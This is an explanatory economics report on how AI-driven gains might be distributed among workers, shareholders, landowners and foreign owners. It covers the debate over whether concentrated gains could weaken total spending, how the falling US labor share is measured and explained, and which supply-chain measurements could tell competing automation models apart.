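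However, workers will not necessarily receive the other 98 percent, because Nordhaus counted only innovators' economic profit, meaning profit above a normal return on investment. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario for 2030, capital income rises by 81 percent even though the model has no economic profit. The historical evidence is therefore a reason to doubt that a few AI laboratories will keep most of the gains, but it is little help in predicting how labor and capital will divide them.

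### Land, energy and minerals

Competition can't remove income that comes from a fixed supply. Suppose a data center site can hold equipment that earns $50 million a year and costs $40 million a year to run, including a normal return for the equipment's owner. The landowner can charge up to $10 million a year in rent. If higher demand for AI raises earnings to $60 million and no other sites are available, the rent can double to $20 million, while the equipment's owner still earns a normal return. If developers can connect new sites to the grid within three years, the extra rent lasts only until then.

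Trammell and Patel expect natural resources' share of income, now about 5 percent, to approach 100 percent if solar panels and robot factories eventually fill the available land. But they think the share may stay low for a long time. Land is still cheap in many places; for example, the price of a median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

The low share also limits how much poor countries can gain from owning resources. Even owning all of the world's natural resources would bring them only about 5 percent of global income. In practice, foreigners own many of the resources in developing countries, including about half of those in South Africa.

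### Who owns US shares

The Federal Reserve's *Distributional Financial Accounts* (2026) estimate how much US households at different levels of wealth own. The table shows shares of all household-owned corporate stock and mutual funds in the third quarter of 2025, calculated from the figures for the top 0.1 percent, the top 1 percent, the next 9 percent, the next 40 percent and the bottom half.

| Households, by wealth | Share of stocks and mutual funds |
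|---|---|
| Richest 0.1% | 23.6% |
| Next 0.9% | 26.6% |
| Next 9% | 37.1% |
| Next 40% | 11.6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1.1% |

If companies earned an extra $1 trillion and households received it in these proportions, the richest 0.1 percent would get about $1.8 million per household and the poorest half about $170.

Stocks are much more concentrated than wealth as a whole. The richest 1 percent own half of the stocks but 31.7 percent of total net worth, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Net Worth Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The share of stocks owned by the group between the 50th and 90th percentiles of wealth peaked at 21.2 percent in 2002 and has been between 11 and 13 percent since 2014. The recent figures are less certain because the Federal Reserve has extrapolated them from the last detailed survey, in 2022.

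Stocks made up a record 33 percent of household wealth at the end of 2025, up from about 27 percent at the internet boom's peak in early 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). But about 42 percent of Americans owned no stocks in 2022, and poorer households hold much of their wealth in their homes. Trammell and Patel argue that an ordinary house will gain little value from automation because it plays no part in making chips, robots or energy.

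Workplace pensions, which the Federal Reserve counts separately, spread ownership more widely. In defined-contribution plans, such as 401(k) accounts, workers own investments whose value rises and falls with the market. The richest 1 percent hold about 12 percent of the money in these plans and about 7 percent of defined-benefit pensions, based on adding the Federal Reserve's figures for the top 0.1 percent and the next 0.9 percent. Defined-benefit plans promise workers a set payment, however, so an AI boom that raises share prices mainly helps the employer or government that must fund those payments.

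### Private companies and late buyers

Private companies' share of US corporate capital has grown from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent, according to Trammell and Patel. They attribute this mainly to the growing importance of technology and other intangible assets. Outsiders find these assets hard to value, and publishing the details could help competitors. A large investor can pay experts to examine a private company, but small investors in a public market can't, so they would offer less for its shares.

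Most workers can't use their retirement accounts to buy shares in a private AI startup, but they can own a small part indirectly, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. Access widened in November 2026, when Anthropic became the first company built around AI to go public, Tangermann (2026) reports in *The Federal Government Is Investigating Nvidia for "Accounting Issues"*.

When a company goes public, the gains that investors already expect go to its existing owners. Suppose early investors value a startup at $10 billion, and it later enters the stock market at $500 billion. The $490 billion increase belongs to the founders, employees and early investors. A pension fund that buys shares at the higher price earns only a normal return if profits turn out as expected. Late buyers also risk losing money if the company disappoints investors. By November 20, Nvidia's shares had fallen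 40 percent in a month, although its latest quarterly profit was double that of a year earlier.

Some proposals would give people a stake without requiring them to buy one. ImpactAlpha describes a plan in which operators of driverless taxis would pay 15 percent of their fare revenue into a trust for displaced drivers. The trust would divide the money among current income for the drivers, shares in the taxi companies and diversified investments. Trammell and Patel instead suggest making it easier for companies to go public and for small investors to pool their savings.

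### Skills, capital and AI

Growiec and colleagues expect human skills to be the most evenly distributed source of income, physical capital to be more concentrated, and AI to be the most concentrated. Each person has one brain, but people can accumulate and inherit capital without limit, and very few companies can afford to train frontier AI models.

This ranking is plausible, but Growiec and colleagues assume it rather than measure it. They support the claim about AI mainly with evidence that a few companies dominate the industry. That evidence doesn't show whether ownership is concentrated, because a dominant company can have millions of shareholders.

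AI software may be the most concentrated asset without earning the most income. In one model, the software needs physical capital, including chips and robots, to produce anything. Once AI can do all essential work, software becomes plentiful and hardware limits output. Hardware's share of income then rises toward 100 percent, so its owners would collect more than the owners of the AI models.

### When the income goes abroad

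GDP includes income that belongs to foreign owners. What residents receive, before taxes and transfers, is

residents' income = wages + residents' part of capital income + residents' part of AI income.

Suppose a country produces $100, of which $60 is wages and $40 is capital income, and foreigners own a tenth of its capital. Residents receive $96. AI then raises output to $130, made up of $55 in wages, $40 from ordinary capital and $35 from AI systems. If foreigners own all the AI systems, residents receive $91. GDP has risen by 30 percent, but residents' income has fallen by 5 percent. If residents own half the AI systems, their income rises by 13 percent.

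If the AI systems run in another country, payments to use them count as imports, so the user country's GDP excludes the foreign company's profit. Local firms that use the systems may still produce more, and consumers may pay lower prices.

Growiec and colleagues apply the same accounting to a future in which AI systems themselves control some of the economy's income. They point out that it makes no difference to a country's people whether income goes to foreign owners or to autonomous AI.

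## Whether narrow gains weaken total spending

Most growth models assume that people will buy whatever an economy can produce. This assumption could fail if AI's gains go to a small group of owners who spend a much smaller share of them than workers would have.

Suppose GDP is $100 and AI shifts $5 a year from households that spend 90 cents of each extra dollar to owners who spend 40 cents. The households cut their spending by $4.50 and the owners raise theirs by $2, so consumption falls by $2.50, or 2.5 percent of GDP. Shopkeepers and their suppliers then lose income from the lost sales and cut back too. If people spend 50 cents less for each dollar of income they lose, and nothing else responds, output eventually falls by 2.5 ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 5 percent.

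### Where the unspent money goes

The owners put the other $3 of their gain into shares, bonds or bank deposits. The households save 50 cents less, so total saving rises by $2.50. With more money available to lend, interest rates fall. Companies then build factories or data centers that would not have been profitable at the old rates, and families build more houses. If this extra investment reaches $2.50, total spending is back at $100.

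In practice, a central bank has to notice the weak spending and cut interest rates. If that is not enough, the government can borrow about $2.80 from the owners and give it to the households that lost income. Those households would spend 90 percent of it, which closes the gap.

### A crisis scenario and its critics

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence* (2026), by the investment research firm CitriniResearch with Alap Shah, presents the demand argument as a memo from June 2028. In the memo, unemployment has reached 10.2 percent, the S&P 500 stock index has fallen 38 percent from its October 2026 peak, and labor's share of GDP has dropped from 56 to 46 percent in four years. The firm called this a scenario, not a prediction, but Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) partly attributed a stock market dip in February 2026 to it.

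In the scenario, companies replace white-collar staff with AI and spend part of the savings on more AI, which lets them cut more jobs. Workers who lose their jobs spend less, and those still employed save more in case they are next. Companies with weaker sales automate further to protect their profits. CitriniResearch uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates among consumers. Lenders later suffer because borrowers with excellent credit took out mortgages they could afford only on professional salaries.

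The trading firm Citadel Securities replied two days later with *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026). The reply starts from the accounting rule that GDP equals spending on consumption, investment, government purchases and net exports, so measured output can't keep rising while total spending collapses. Owners consume less of their income than workers do, but they also reinvest profits and pay taxes on them. The firm argues that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, almost complete replacement of workers, no government response, very little new investment and unlimited growth in computing power.

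The accounting rule is a good objection to Ghost GDP, but it doesn't rule out a recession. If nobody buys the extra output, companies stop producing it, and the accounts balance at a lower GDP. This happens in CitriniResearch's scenario too, where real GDP starts to fall in 2027. A short recession also doesn't require conditions as strict as those Citadel Securities lists. A shift of 5 percent of GDP is enough to open a gap if interest rates and government policy respond slowly.

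But CitriniResearch overlooks where some of the money goes. In one of its examples, a company cuts its payroll from $100 million to $70 million and raises its AI spending from $5 million to $20 million. That leaves $15 million a year for shareholders or customers. Suppose the laid-off staff cut their spending by $27 million, which is 90 percent of their lost pay, and the AI suppliers spend their extra $15 million on chips, power and staff. If shareholders receive the remaining $15 million and spend 40 percent of it, total spending falls by $6 million. If competition forces the company to cut its prices instead, and customers spend 90 percent of what they save, total spending rises by $1.5 million.

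CitriniResearch also doubts that rate cuts would help, because an AI agent could still do the work of a $180,000 product manager for $200 a month. Lower rates would not bring back the manager's salary, but they could restore total spending by encouraging others to borrow and invest.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, reports that the economist Tyler Cowen and the *Financial Times* columnist Robert Armstrong also leaned toward Citadel Securities' view. Armstrong later discussed a possible precedent for CitriniResearch's scenario, the "Engels' pause" in industrializing Britain, when wages stagnated while output per person grew. Because output kept growing, the pause is a precedent for a falling labor share but not for a collapse in demand.

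### Firms that automate away their customers

Companies could see such a slump coming and still not slow down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, model an industry whose workers are also its customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the entire cost saving, but the worker's lost spending hurts every firm in the industry. The gain to one firm from automating one more task is

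gain = cost saving − (lost spending ÷ number of firms) − cost of integrating AI.

In their main numerical example, a task costs $100 in wages or $30 with AI, so automating it saves the firm $70. Displaced workers recover 30 percent of their lost income from new jobs or benefits, which leaves them $70 short per task. Workers spend half of their income in the industry, so each automated task reduces the industry's sales by $35. With seven firms, the one that automates loses only $5 of this. The cost of integrating AI rises as a firm automates more, from zero for the first task to $100 for the last.

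| Compared with no automation | Firms act together | Seven firms compete | Very many firms compete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks automated | 35% | 65% | 70% |
| Workers' income | −24.5% | −45.5% | −49% |
| Profit per $100 of original wages | +$6.10 | +$1.60 | $0 |

Competition makes both workers and owners worse off than they would be if firms acted together. A promise to automate less would not last, because each firm gains by automating no matter what the others do. A universal basic income would support sales, but firms would automate just as much, because the payments do not depend on how much they automate. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task, equal to the sales that other firms lose as a result. With seven firms, the tax would be $30 per task.

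The model is less useful for predicting a recession. In its basic version, the industry always produces the same amount and prices fall until customers buy all of it, so automation reduces revenue but not output. If owners spent half of the cost savings in the industry, the problem would disappear in this example. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider that much spending unrealistic, but they leave out investment, interest rates and the central bank, which are the main parts of the standard reply. They expect the problem to be worse in an economy with many industries, because layoffs in one reduce sales in all of them. But owners' spending and investment would reach those other industries too.

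They suggest looking for industries where profits fall during mass layoffs, since cheaper technology would normally raise profits. They also acknowledge that displacement is not yet large enough for this to show up.

### When lower interest rates are not enough

Central banks can't cut interest rates far below zero, because people would hold cash instead. If rates are already near that floor when owners start saving more, investment may not rise enough to replace the lost consumption. Prices and wages could in principle fall until people could afford everything the economy produces, but companies change both slowly, and falling prices make existing debts harder to repay.

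Investment also depends on expected sales. Equitable Growth's *Income inequality and aggregate demand in the United States* describes how a slump can reinforce itself when interest rates cannot fall any further. Lower spending reduces employment, which reduces spending again, and companies cut investment because they expect employment to stay low.

The initial fall in consumption depends on how much spending habits differ between those who gain income and those who lose it. Auclert and Rognlie (2018), in *Inequality and Aggregate Demand*, find that higher inequality lowers output in the short run, but only slightly, because people with higher incomes spend only a little less of an extra dollar. If owners in the opening example spent 80 cents of an extra dollar instead of 40, consumption would fall by 0.5 percent of GDP instead of 2.5 percent. But AI could differ from past changes in inequality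 by shifting income toward owners who spend unusually little.

Auclert and Rognlie also find a small long-run effect if inequality rises because some people earn permanently more than others. The effect can be large if people's incomes become riskier, because they then save more as protection. A lasting pay gap between electricians and accountants might therefore have little effect on total spending, while constant fear of being replaced could have a much larger one. The effect also depends heavily on interest rates. In Auclert and Rognlie's 2016 version of *Inequality and Aggregate Demand*, a permanent rise in inequality causes a permanent slump if real rates never change.

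Borrowing can delay the problem. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas base their assumption that owners spend less partly on *Indebted Demand* (2021), in which Atif Mian, Ludwig Straub and Amir Sufi model rich households that lend their savings to everyone else. The loans support spending at first, but interest payments then move income back to the lenders. Suppose the households in the opening example borrow $2.50 a year from the owners to keep up their spending. After ten years they owe $25 and, at 4 percent interest, pay the owners $1 a year, which reduces total spending by another 50 cents. Interest rates have to keep falling to offset this, until they can fall no further. Government borrowing has the same weakness if taxes on ordinary households pay the interest.

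The floor on interest rates can also affect saving before rates reach it. In the model in *Inequality and the Zero Lower Bound*, households adjust their saving to how often they expect rates to be stuck at the floor, so a low inflation target can affect real interest rates even in the long run.

An AI boom would probably push interest rates up from the floor at first. If AI is productive enough to shift a large part of income to owners, new machines should earn high returns and companies should want to borrow. Rates are more likely to hit the floor if investors lose confidence after workers have already lost income, or if owners prefer safe bonds to risky AI investments.

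### Who does the spending in 2026

CitriniResearch says the top 10 percent of earners account for more than half of US consumer spending, and the top 20 percent for about 65 percent. The household spending figures for 2022 imply a smaller share for the top 20 percent. If the richest fifth spends 4.3 times as much as the poorest fifth, its share can't exceed 52 percent, because each of the three middle fifths spends at least as much as the poorest. Such surveys may miss some spending by the rich, so the true share could be higher.

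Rich households account for a large share of total spending because they have a lot of income, which does not mean they spend most of an extra dollar. White-collar layoffs therefore reduce spending less per dollar of lost income than CitriniResearch suggests. A well-paid manager who loses $100,000 probably cuts spending by less than four cleaners who lose $25,000 each.

Shareholders may also spend AI's gains before the profits arrive, because they feel richer when share prices rise. Bigot and Espic (2026), in *Are stock market valuations fuelling US consumption?*, estimate that rising household wealth accounted for about half of the 2.1 percent growth in US consumption in 2025. Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026) reports that their estimate implies about 2.7 cents of extra spending for each dollar of stock wealth. At that rate, if investors expect an extra dollar of yearly profit to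 last and value it at $20, shareholders spend 54 cents more a year, compared with 40 cents in the opening example.

Estimates of this effect vary widely. Bigot and Espic's figure amounts to about 0.7 percentage points of GDP growth in 2025, while the French statistics office INSEE (2026) estimates the boost from wealth at 0.1 points. INSEE describes its figure as an effect of AI, so it may count only part of the rise in share prices.

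Spending that depends on share prices can also disappear quickly. Econbrowser considers what would happen if stocks did not recover from a drop of about $3 trillion in late 2026. If people spent 2.7 cents less per year for each dollar of stock wealth lost, consumption would fall by $81 billion a year, or about 0.4 percent. Consumption had grown by 2.5 percent in the year to the third quarter, so this alone would slow growth but not cause a recession. Panic in financial markets could make the damage worse.

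Citadel Securities puts AI investment in 2026 at $650 billion, or about 2 percent of GDP. The United States imports many of the computers and chips, and Econbrowser shows that these imports offset much of the investment's direct contribution to GDP. The investment therefore fills much less of the 2.5 percent gap in the opening example than its size suggests. For the same reason, the end of the boom would reduce US GDP by less than the investment figures imply.

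In early 2026 the immediate risk was arguably too much spending. In *Infl-AI-tion Risks*, Flight (2026) expected AI investment, lower immigration and tariffs to raise inflation.

CitriniResearch's scenario also has the layoffs that start its spiral beginning in early 2026, but economists at Goldman Sachs saw no such wave that year, according to *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The economists expect hiring and layoffs to stay low through 2027 and AI to displace more workers after that, according to *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron, 2026).

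### A recession or slower growth

A shortage of demand keeps output below the economy's capacity until lower interest rates, price changes or government spending restore demand. Capacity may be larger by then if owners' savings have paid for more machines. The shortage would reduce long-run growth only if it lasted, as it does in Auclert and Rognlie's model with a fixed interest rate, or if it discouraged investment and research for many years.

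Household consumption can also fall without any shortage of demand. In Bayraktar's adverse scenario, it falls even though prices adjust freely and all output is used, so interest rate cuts would not solve the problem.

The demand argument therefore matters more to forecasts for specific years around 2030 than to long-run forecasts such as Korinek and Suh's 18 percent growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has projected growth of 5 to 10 percent a year with unemployment of 10 to 20 percent. Delilah Rothenberg, who runs a nonprofit that works with investors to reduce inequality, objects in ImpactAlpha that so many unemployed people could not buy the output. Her organization estimates that lost labor income could put $15 trillion to $72 trillion of economic value at risk, but it deliberately excludes AI's productivity gains from these figures.

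Fast growth and high unemployment can occur together if companies do most of the buying. Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario has both, and requires investment equal to about half of US output. While that investment continues, the economy is more likely to run short of equipment than of customers.

The risk to total spending comes when the building slows down. In that scenario, owners' yearly income after depreciation is higher by about 23 percent of no-AI GDP. If they consume 40 cents of each extra dollar, they save about 14 percent of no-AI GDP every year. Normal growth would absorb some of this saving, because a larger capital stock needs more investment to keep pace. For the economy to sell everything it can produce, companies, households, governments or foreigners would have to borrow and spend the rest.

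## What the fall in the US labor share does and does not show

The argument about weak demand assumes that AI will move income from workers to owners. US workers now receive their smallest recorded share of income, but that share started to fall about twenty years before companies used AI widely, and economists disagree about why. The record low therefore doesn't by itself show that AI has begun to shift income to owners.

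### The record and its revisions

The most widely quoted US measure of labor's share covers the nonfarm business sector, which produces about 76 percent of GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reports that labor received 53.0 percent of the sector's output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since the series began in 1947.

Many reports instead give 52.8 percent for the second quarter. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) takes this number from a November speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve. It matches the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, but the bureau has since revised its estimates of output and pay. The new data imply about 53.4 percent for that quarter, using the relation

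labor share = labor cost per unit of output ÷ price per unit of output.

The table compares figures that the Bureau of Labor Statistics and Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job site Indeed, gave at the time with figures derived from the bureau's November 2026 data.

| Quarter | Earlier figures | November 2026 data |
|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | — | 53.9% |
| Fourth, 2025 | 53.8% | 54.1% |
| First, 2026 | 54.1%, then 53.7% | 54.0% |
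| Second, 2026 | 52.9%, then 52.8% | 53.4% |
| Third, 2026 | — | 53.0% |

The revisions are about as large as the quarterly changes, and the bureau will publish another revision on December 8, so a single record low means little. The long decline, however, is much larger than any of these revisions. According to Barr, labor's share stayed between 60 and 65 percent after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001. The bureau's data imply a labor share of 56.5 percent in 2017 and 54.7 percent in early 2024.

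The Boston Fed's *Market Power, Technological Change, and the Post-pandemic Labor Share Decline* (2026) describes a sharp drop in the US labor share from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s, a stable decade after the 2007–2009 recession, and a new decline since the pandemic. *The Post‑COVID Decline in the Labor Share*, a post by Audoly, Guerin and colleagues (2026) on the New York Fed's blog Liberty Street Economics, puts the share 1.6 points below its pre-pandemic level.

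### Pay, productivity and prices

Labor's share falls when pay grows more slowly than productivity and prices combined. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, hourly pay rose by 4.5 percent, output per hour by 2.1 percent and the price of that output by 4.1 percent. Labor's share therefore fell by about 1.7 percent, or 0.9 percentage points.

Workers' real hourly pay still rose 1.0 percent from a year earlier, because consumer prices rose less than the prices of what businesses produced.

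The drop in the second quarter came more from inflation than from productivity growth. Output prices rose at an annual rate of 7.0 percent, while hourly pay rose at 4.0 percent and productivity at 2.1 percent. If prices had risen at 2 percent with the same pay and productivity growth, labor's share would hardly have changed. *'I don't think there's a floor'* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a spring and summer of oil-driven inflation. When oil prices rise, domestic oil producers earn more profit with the same workers and equipment, so labor's share falls without any automation. This part of the decline could reverse if oil prices fall or wages catch up.

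### Why other measures give other levels

Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026). This puts 2026 on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. Corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026).

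Forecasters start from higher labor shares. Korinek and colleagues use 60 percent in their 2030 scenarios, and Korinek and Suh use 66 percent. Differences in definition are large enough to explain gaps of this size. An imaginary economy with a GDP of $100 and roughly the same proportions as the United States can show this.

| | Output | Employees' pay | Self-employed people's labor income | Other income |
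|---|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses | $77 | $37 | $4 | $36 |
| Government and nonprofits | $16 | $13 | $0 | $3 |
| Owner-occupied housing | $7 | $0 | $0 | $7 |
| Whole economy | $100 | $50 | $4 | $46 |

Suppose also that $16 of the output only replaces buildings and equipment that have lost value. Economists could then report any of the following labor shares.

| Measure | Labor share |
|---|---|
| Whole economy, employees only | 50% |
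| Businesses, including the self-employed | 53% |
| Whole economy, including the self-employed | 54% |
| The same, without owner-occupied housing | 58% |
| Whole economy, including the self-employed, after depreciation | 64% |

Housing lowers labor's share because GDP includes the rent that homeowners would pay if they were tenants, and almost none of this rent pays for work. Government raises labor's share because most of what statisticians count as government output is the pay of public employees. The Bureau of Labor Statistics leaves both out of its measure. It includes an estimate of self-employed people's labor income, which assumes they earn as much per hour as employees in the same sector.

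In Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario, labor's share falls from 60 to 56.1 percent by 2030. The bureau's figure is already 53.0 percent, but it uses a different definition of labor's share, so it doesn't show that the economy has passed the scenario's 2030 level four years early.

### Which choices shrink the decline

A definition affects the trend only if the income it leaves out or reclassifies changes over time. Business owners' pay is an example. Suppose a doctor who owns a practice earns a $400,000 salary. If she incorporates the practice in a way that lets her take half of this as profit, measured labor income falls by $200,000, although she does the same work for the same money. The bureau's adjustment for self-employment doesn't correct this, because owners of incorporated businesses count as employees of their own companies.

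econjared, in *What's Up, i.e. Down, With the Labor Share?*, reports research that attributes about a third of the decline to this kind of relabeling. Most of the missing labor income is in professional services, finance and health care, where the owners often do the work themselves.

Depreciation can even reverse the trend. Suppose labor income in the $100 economy falls from $56 to $54 while depreciation rises from $12 to $16, because companies buy more computers and software that quickly lose value. Labor's share of GDP falls by two points, but its share of income after depreciation rises from 63.6 percent (56/88) to 64.3 percent (54/84). During an AI investment boom, the usual measures will therefore overstate how much owners gain, because part of their income goes to replacing old chips.

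The way statisticians count software and research also affects the trend. Suppose a company has $100 of sales and a $60 payroll, of which $10 goes to engineers who write software for the company's own use. If statisticians treat the software as a running cost, labor's share is 60 percent. If they count it as investment, as they do in the United States, the company's output is $110 and labor's share is about 55 percent. As companies devote more of their payroll to such work, the measured share falls. The fall isn't simply an error, because the owners do gain a valuable asset.

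Official statistics can miss labor income when workers are paid in company shares. If an engineer keeps her shares in an AI startup and they double in value, the increase is a capital gain, which GDP leaves out. Someone who counts that gain as part of her pay would conclude that the official labor share is too low.

These choices make the decline smaller but probably don't explain all of it. Barr said a downward trend remains after adjustments, and the Boston Fed found that the post-pandemic decline appears across different measures.

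### Rival explanations

In *The Elusive Explanation for the Declining Labor Share*, Grossman and Oberfield (2021) review studies that attribute the decline to technology, globalization, market power, weaker bargaining by workers, slower population growth or rising education. They conclude that the studies together explain the decline "many times over".

The causes of the fall in labor's share overlap. Suppose a large online retailer develops better logistics software. It needs fewer workers per sale, takes customers from small shops, buys more from China and can eventually raise its prices. Its warehouse workers also have fewer other employers to choose from. Separate studies could attribute the same fall in labor's share to automation, concentration, globalization, markups or workers' weak bargaining power.

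Grossman and Oberfield also warn about studies that compare industries or regions. If labor's share fell five points more in industries with many robots than in those with few, this doesn't show that robots lowered the national share by five points. Customers and displaced workers may have moved to other industries, and robots may have affected those industries too.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, only automation lowered labor's share, although economists often treat automation and cheaper equipment as one explanation for the decline. Cheaper equipment can explain it only if Karabarbounis is right that capital and labor are gross substitutes in the long run.

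Concentration can lower labor's share without any company changing how it operates. Suppose two firms have equal sales, and labor receives 70 percent of income in the first and 40 percent in the second, for an average of 55 percent. If the second firm grows to 70 percent of the market, the average falls to 49 percent. The second firm might grow because it is more productive, so concentration alone isn't evidence that firms are overcharging.

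Employers may also pay workers less than they contribute. Economists writing in ProMarket estimate that production workers in US manufacturing received their full competitive value in 1972 but only about half of it by 2014. Labor's share fell about three times as much in manufacturing as in the whole economy, so these workers are not typical. The economists also find that technology played a role.

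In *Bargaining Power, Structural Change, and the Falling U.S. Labor Share*, Cauvel and Pacitti (2021) argue that globalization, concentration and technology all lower labor's share mainly by weakening workers' bargaining position. They measure that position by how much a worker loses when a job ends. Their account fits the first years after the pandemic less well, because labor's share fell even though unemployment was low and record numbers of workers quit.

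The causes of the first stage may not explain the second. In its earlier *Productivity Improvements and Markup Normalization Can Support Further Wage Gains*, the Boston Fed took the stability of the 2010s as a sign that some of those causes had largely stopped lowering labor's share. The recent decline is broad across industries, and many services face little competition from imports, so globalization is a weak explanation for it.

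In a November 2026 study, the Boston Fed compared market power and technology as explanations for the post-pandemic decline in the labor share. It found that technology played some role but saw only limited evidence that market power had increased independently of technology. Technology may also have given some firms more market power. The finding is relevant to AI but doesn't isolate its effect, because companies were also buying ordinary software and machinery.

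### How much AI could explain so far

Even if AI caused the entire fall in labor's share since early 2024, it would account for only 1.7 percentage points of a total decline of 7 to 12 points from the postwar range of 60 to 65 percent. That is at most about a quarter of the decline, assuming labor's share would not have risen without AI.

Korinek and colleagues' estimates suggest a much smaller effect. They imply that people or firms used AI for only about 1.4 percent of human tasks in mid-2026. If half of that use was automation and new tasks replaced half of the automated ones, as in their modest scenario, labor's share would have fallen by 0.35 percent of its value, or about 0.2 percentage points. If 90 percent of that use was automation and no new tasks appeared, it would have fallen by 0.7 points. AI would explain about a tenth of the fall since early 2024 in the first of these two cases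 and two-fifths in the second.

Other evidence points to a small effect. IANS's *US* (2026) quotes Barr as saying that AI has displaced relatively few workers and has made some more productive. Output per hour has grown by 2.2 percent a year since late 2019, the same as the average since 1947. Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consulting firm EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind the recent divergence largely predate the AI boom.

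AI can also lower labor's share without replacing any workers, by creating large profits for its suppliers. Nvidia's operating income is running at about 1 percent of GDP, and its revenue has doubled in a year. If its profit margin was similar a year ago, its profits have grown by about 0.5 percent of GDP. The cloud companies that buy its chips count them as investment, so their profits before depreciation do not fall by the same amount. If all of Nvidia's extra profit appeared in US business income, it would lower labor's share by about 0.35 percentage points, more than a third of the past year's decline. The actual effect is probably smaller, because some of the profit may be recorded abroad.

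Krugman (2026) writes in *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy* that the boom also reduces demand for labor, because data centers compete for capital with housing and factories but employ far fewer people per dollar invested. He expects this to slow wage growth rather than cause mass unemployment. Data centers do support some jobs during construction. Roytburg cites a Chicago manager who told the Federal Reserve that construction and manufacturing would be in recession without the data centers.

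Daco points out that the gains from the 1990s technology boom first went to a few companies but then spread, and wages rose. This is an encouraging precedent for pay, but labor's share fell sharply from the late 1990s to the mid-2000s.

### What the models predict for these years

A model with a constant labor share fits the past twenty-five years poorly. But the record low provides almost no evidence about whether full automation will eventually take the share to zero. In Restrepo's model, the ceiling on labor's share is still about 99.9 percent at today's computing power, so a fall to 53 percent must have other causes. Jones and Tonetti's three futures, in which the share ends at 0, 63 or 100 percent, all start from the same historical data.

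The record is more relevant to the 2030 scenarios, although the existing trend makes them hard to test. Since early 2024, labor's share has fallen by about 0.7 percentage points a year. At that rate it would fall another 2.3 points by the start of 2030, even if AI had no further effect. If the scenarios' proportional declines are applied to the current share of 53 percent, it falls by 0.5 points in the modest scenario, 3.4 in the substantial one and 13 in the extreme one. A share of about 50 percent in 2030 could therefore mean that AI had a substantial effect, or that the existing decline had continued and AI had added slightly to it. A share near 40 percent would be much harder to explain without AI.

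## Measurements that would tell the models apart

Labor's share of income can fall for a while under full automation, lasting weak links or strong demand for human work, so economists also need measurements that would differ among the three. None of these scenarios determines who will own the machines, so ownership has to be measured separately.

### The labor in the AI supply chain

If companies can build chips, power plants and data centers with ever less labor, capital is close to reproducing itself. Testing this requires counting labor throughout the supply chain, including the workers in server factories as well as the staff of data centers. Economists trace these supply chains with input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other industry.

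Suppose there are only two industries, and each $100 of their sales divides as follows.

| | Wages | Capital income | Purchases from the other industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centers | $5 | $35 | $60 |
| Equipment makers | $40 | $40 | $20 |

Let D and E be the labor content of a dollar of sales in each industry, meaning the industry's own wages plus the wages its suppliers pay:

D = 0.05 + 0.60 × E

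E = 0.40 + 0.20 × D

The solution is D = 0.33 and E = 0.47. Data centers pay their own staff only 5 cents of each dollar, but 33 cents reaches workers somewhere in the supply chain. If data centers replaced all their staff and kept the savings, the labor content would fall only to 27 cents. If equipment makers instead halved their wage bill, the labor content would fall to 19 cents.

Trammell told Patel in June 2026 that capital's share of US computer and electronic products, including the supply chain, has been very stable at around 50 percent. Labor still gets about half, so Trammell concludes that in this sense nothing has been completely automated yet. *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026) uses information and communication technology as a stand-in for the AI industry. In the three regions it covers, labor's share of income in that sector was only 2 to 8 percentage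 points lower than in the whole economy in 2020. Both figures cover much more than AI, so a separate estimate for AI chips, data centers and their power supply would be more useful.

Full automation implies that the labor content of machines will fall toward zero, while lasting weak links in building machines would keep it above zero. The human-services view is compatible with either outcome, because it depends on what consumers buy rather than on how companies make machines.

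The figure depends heavily on how economists treat equipment. Standard input-output tables count servers as investment, not as a current purchase. In the example, the data centers' $60 would then look like capital income, and their labor content would appear to be 5 cents instead of 33. To avoid this, economists have to add data on which industries produce each industry's equipment.

Simpler statistics can mislead in the opposite direction. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Computer and Electronic Products* (2025) puts capital's share at 14 percent in 1987 and 16 percent in 2000, far below Trammell's 50 percent. In a related series, the Bureau's *Capital Share for Manufacturing* (2025), the denominator is the total cost of production, which includes purchased materials, so a low capital share doesn't mean that labor receives the rest.

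Market power can also look like automation. If the equipment makers doubled their prices, wages would fall from 40 to 20 percent of sales, even though each machine took as much work to build as before. *Labor Share, Markups, and Input-Output Linkages* finds that rising markups were the main reason labor's share fell, and that supply chains amplified their effect. Counting hours of work per unit of computing power would avoid this problem. The count would have to include foreign workers, since AI-related products made up 23 percent of US imports in 2025, according to Axios.

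### Labor's share when capital grows quickly

An AI boom also tests whether capital and labor are gross substitutes. Suppose labor starts with 53 percent of income and capital per worker grows by half. In the CES formula, labor's share rises to 63 percent if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and falls to 48 percent if it is 2.

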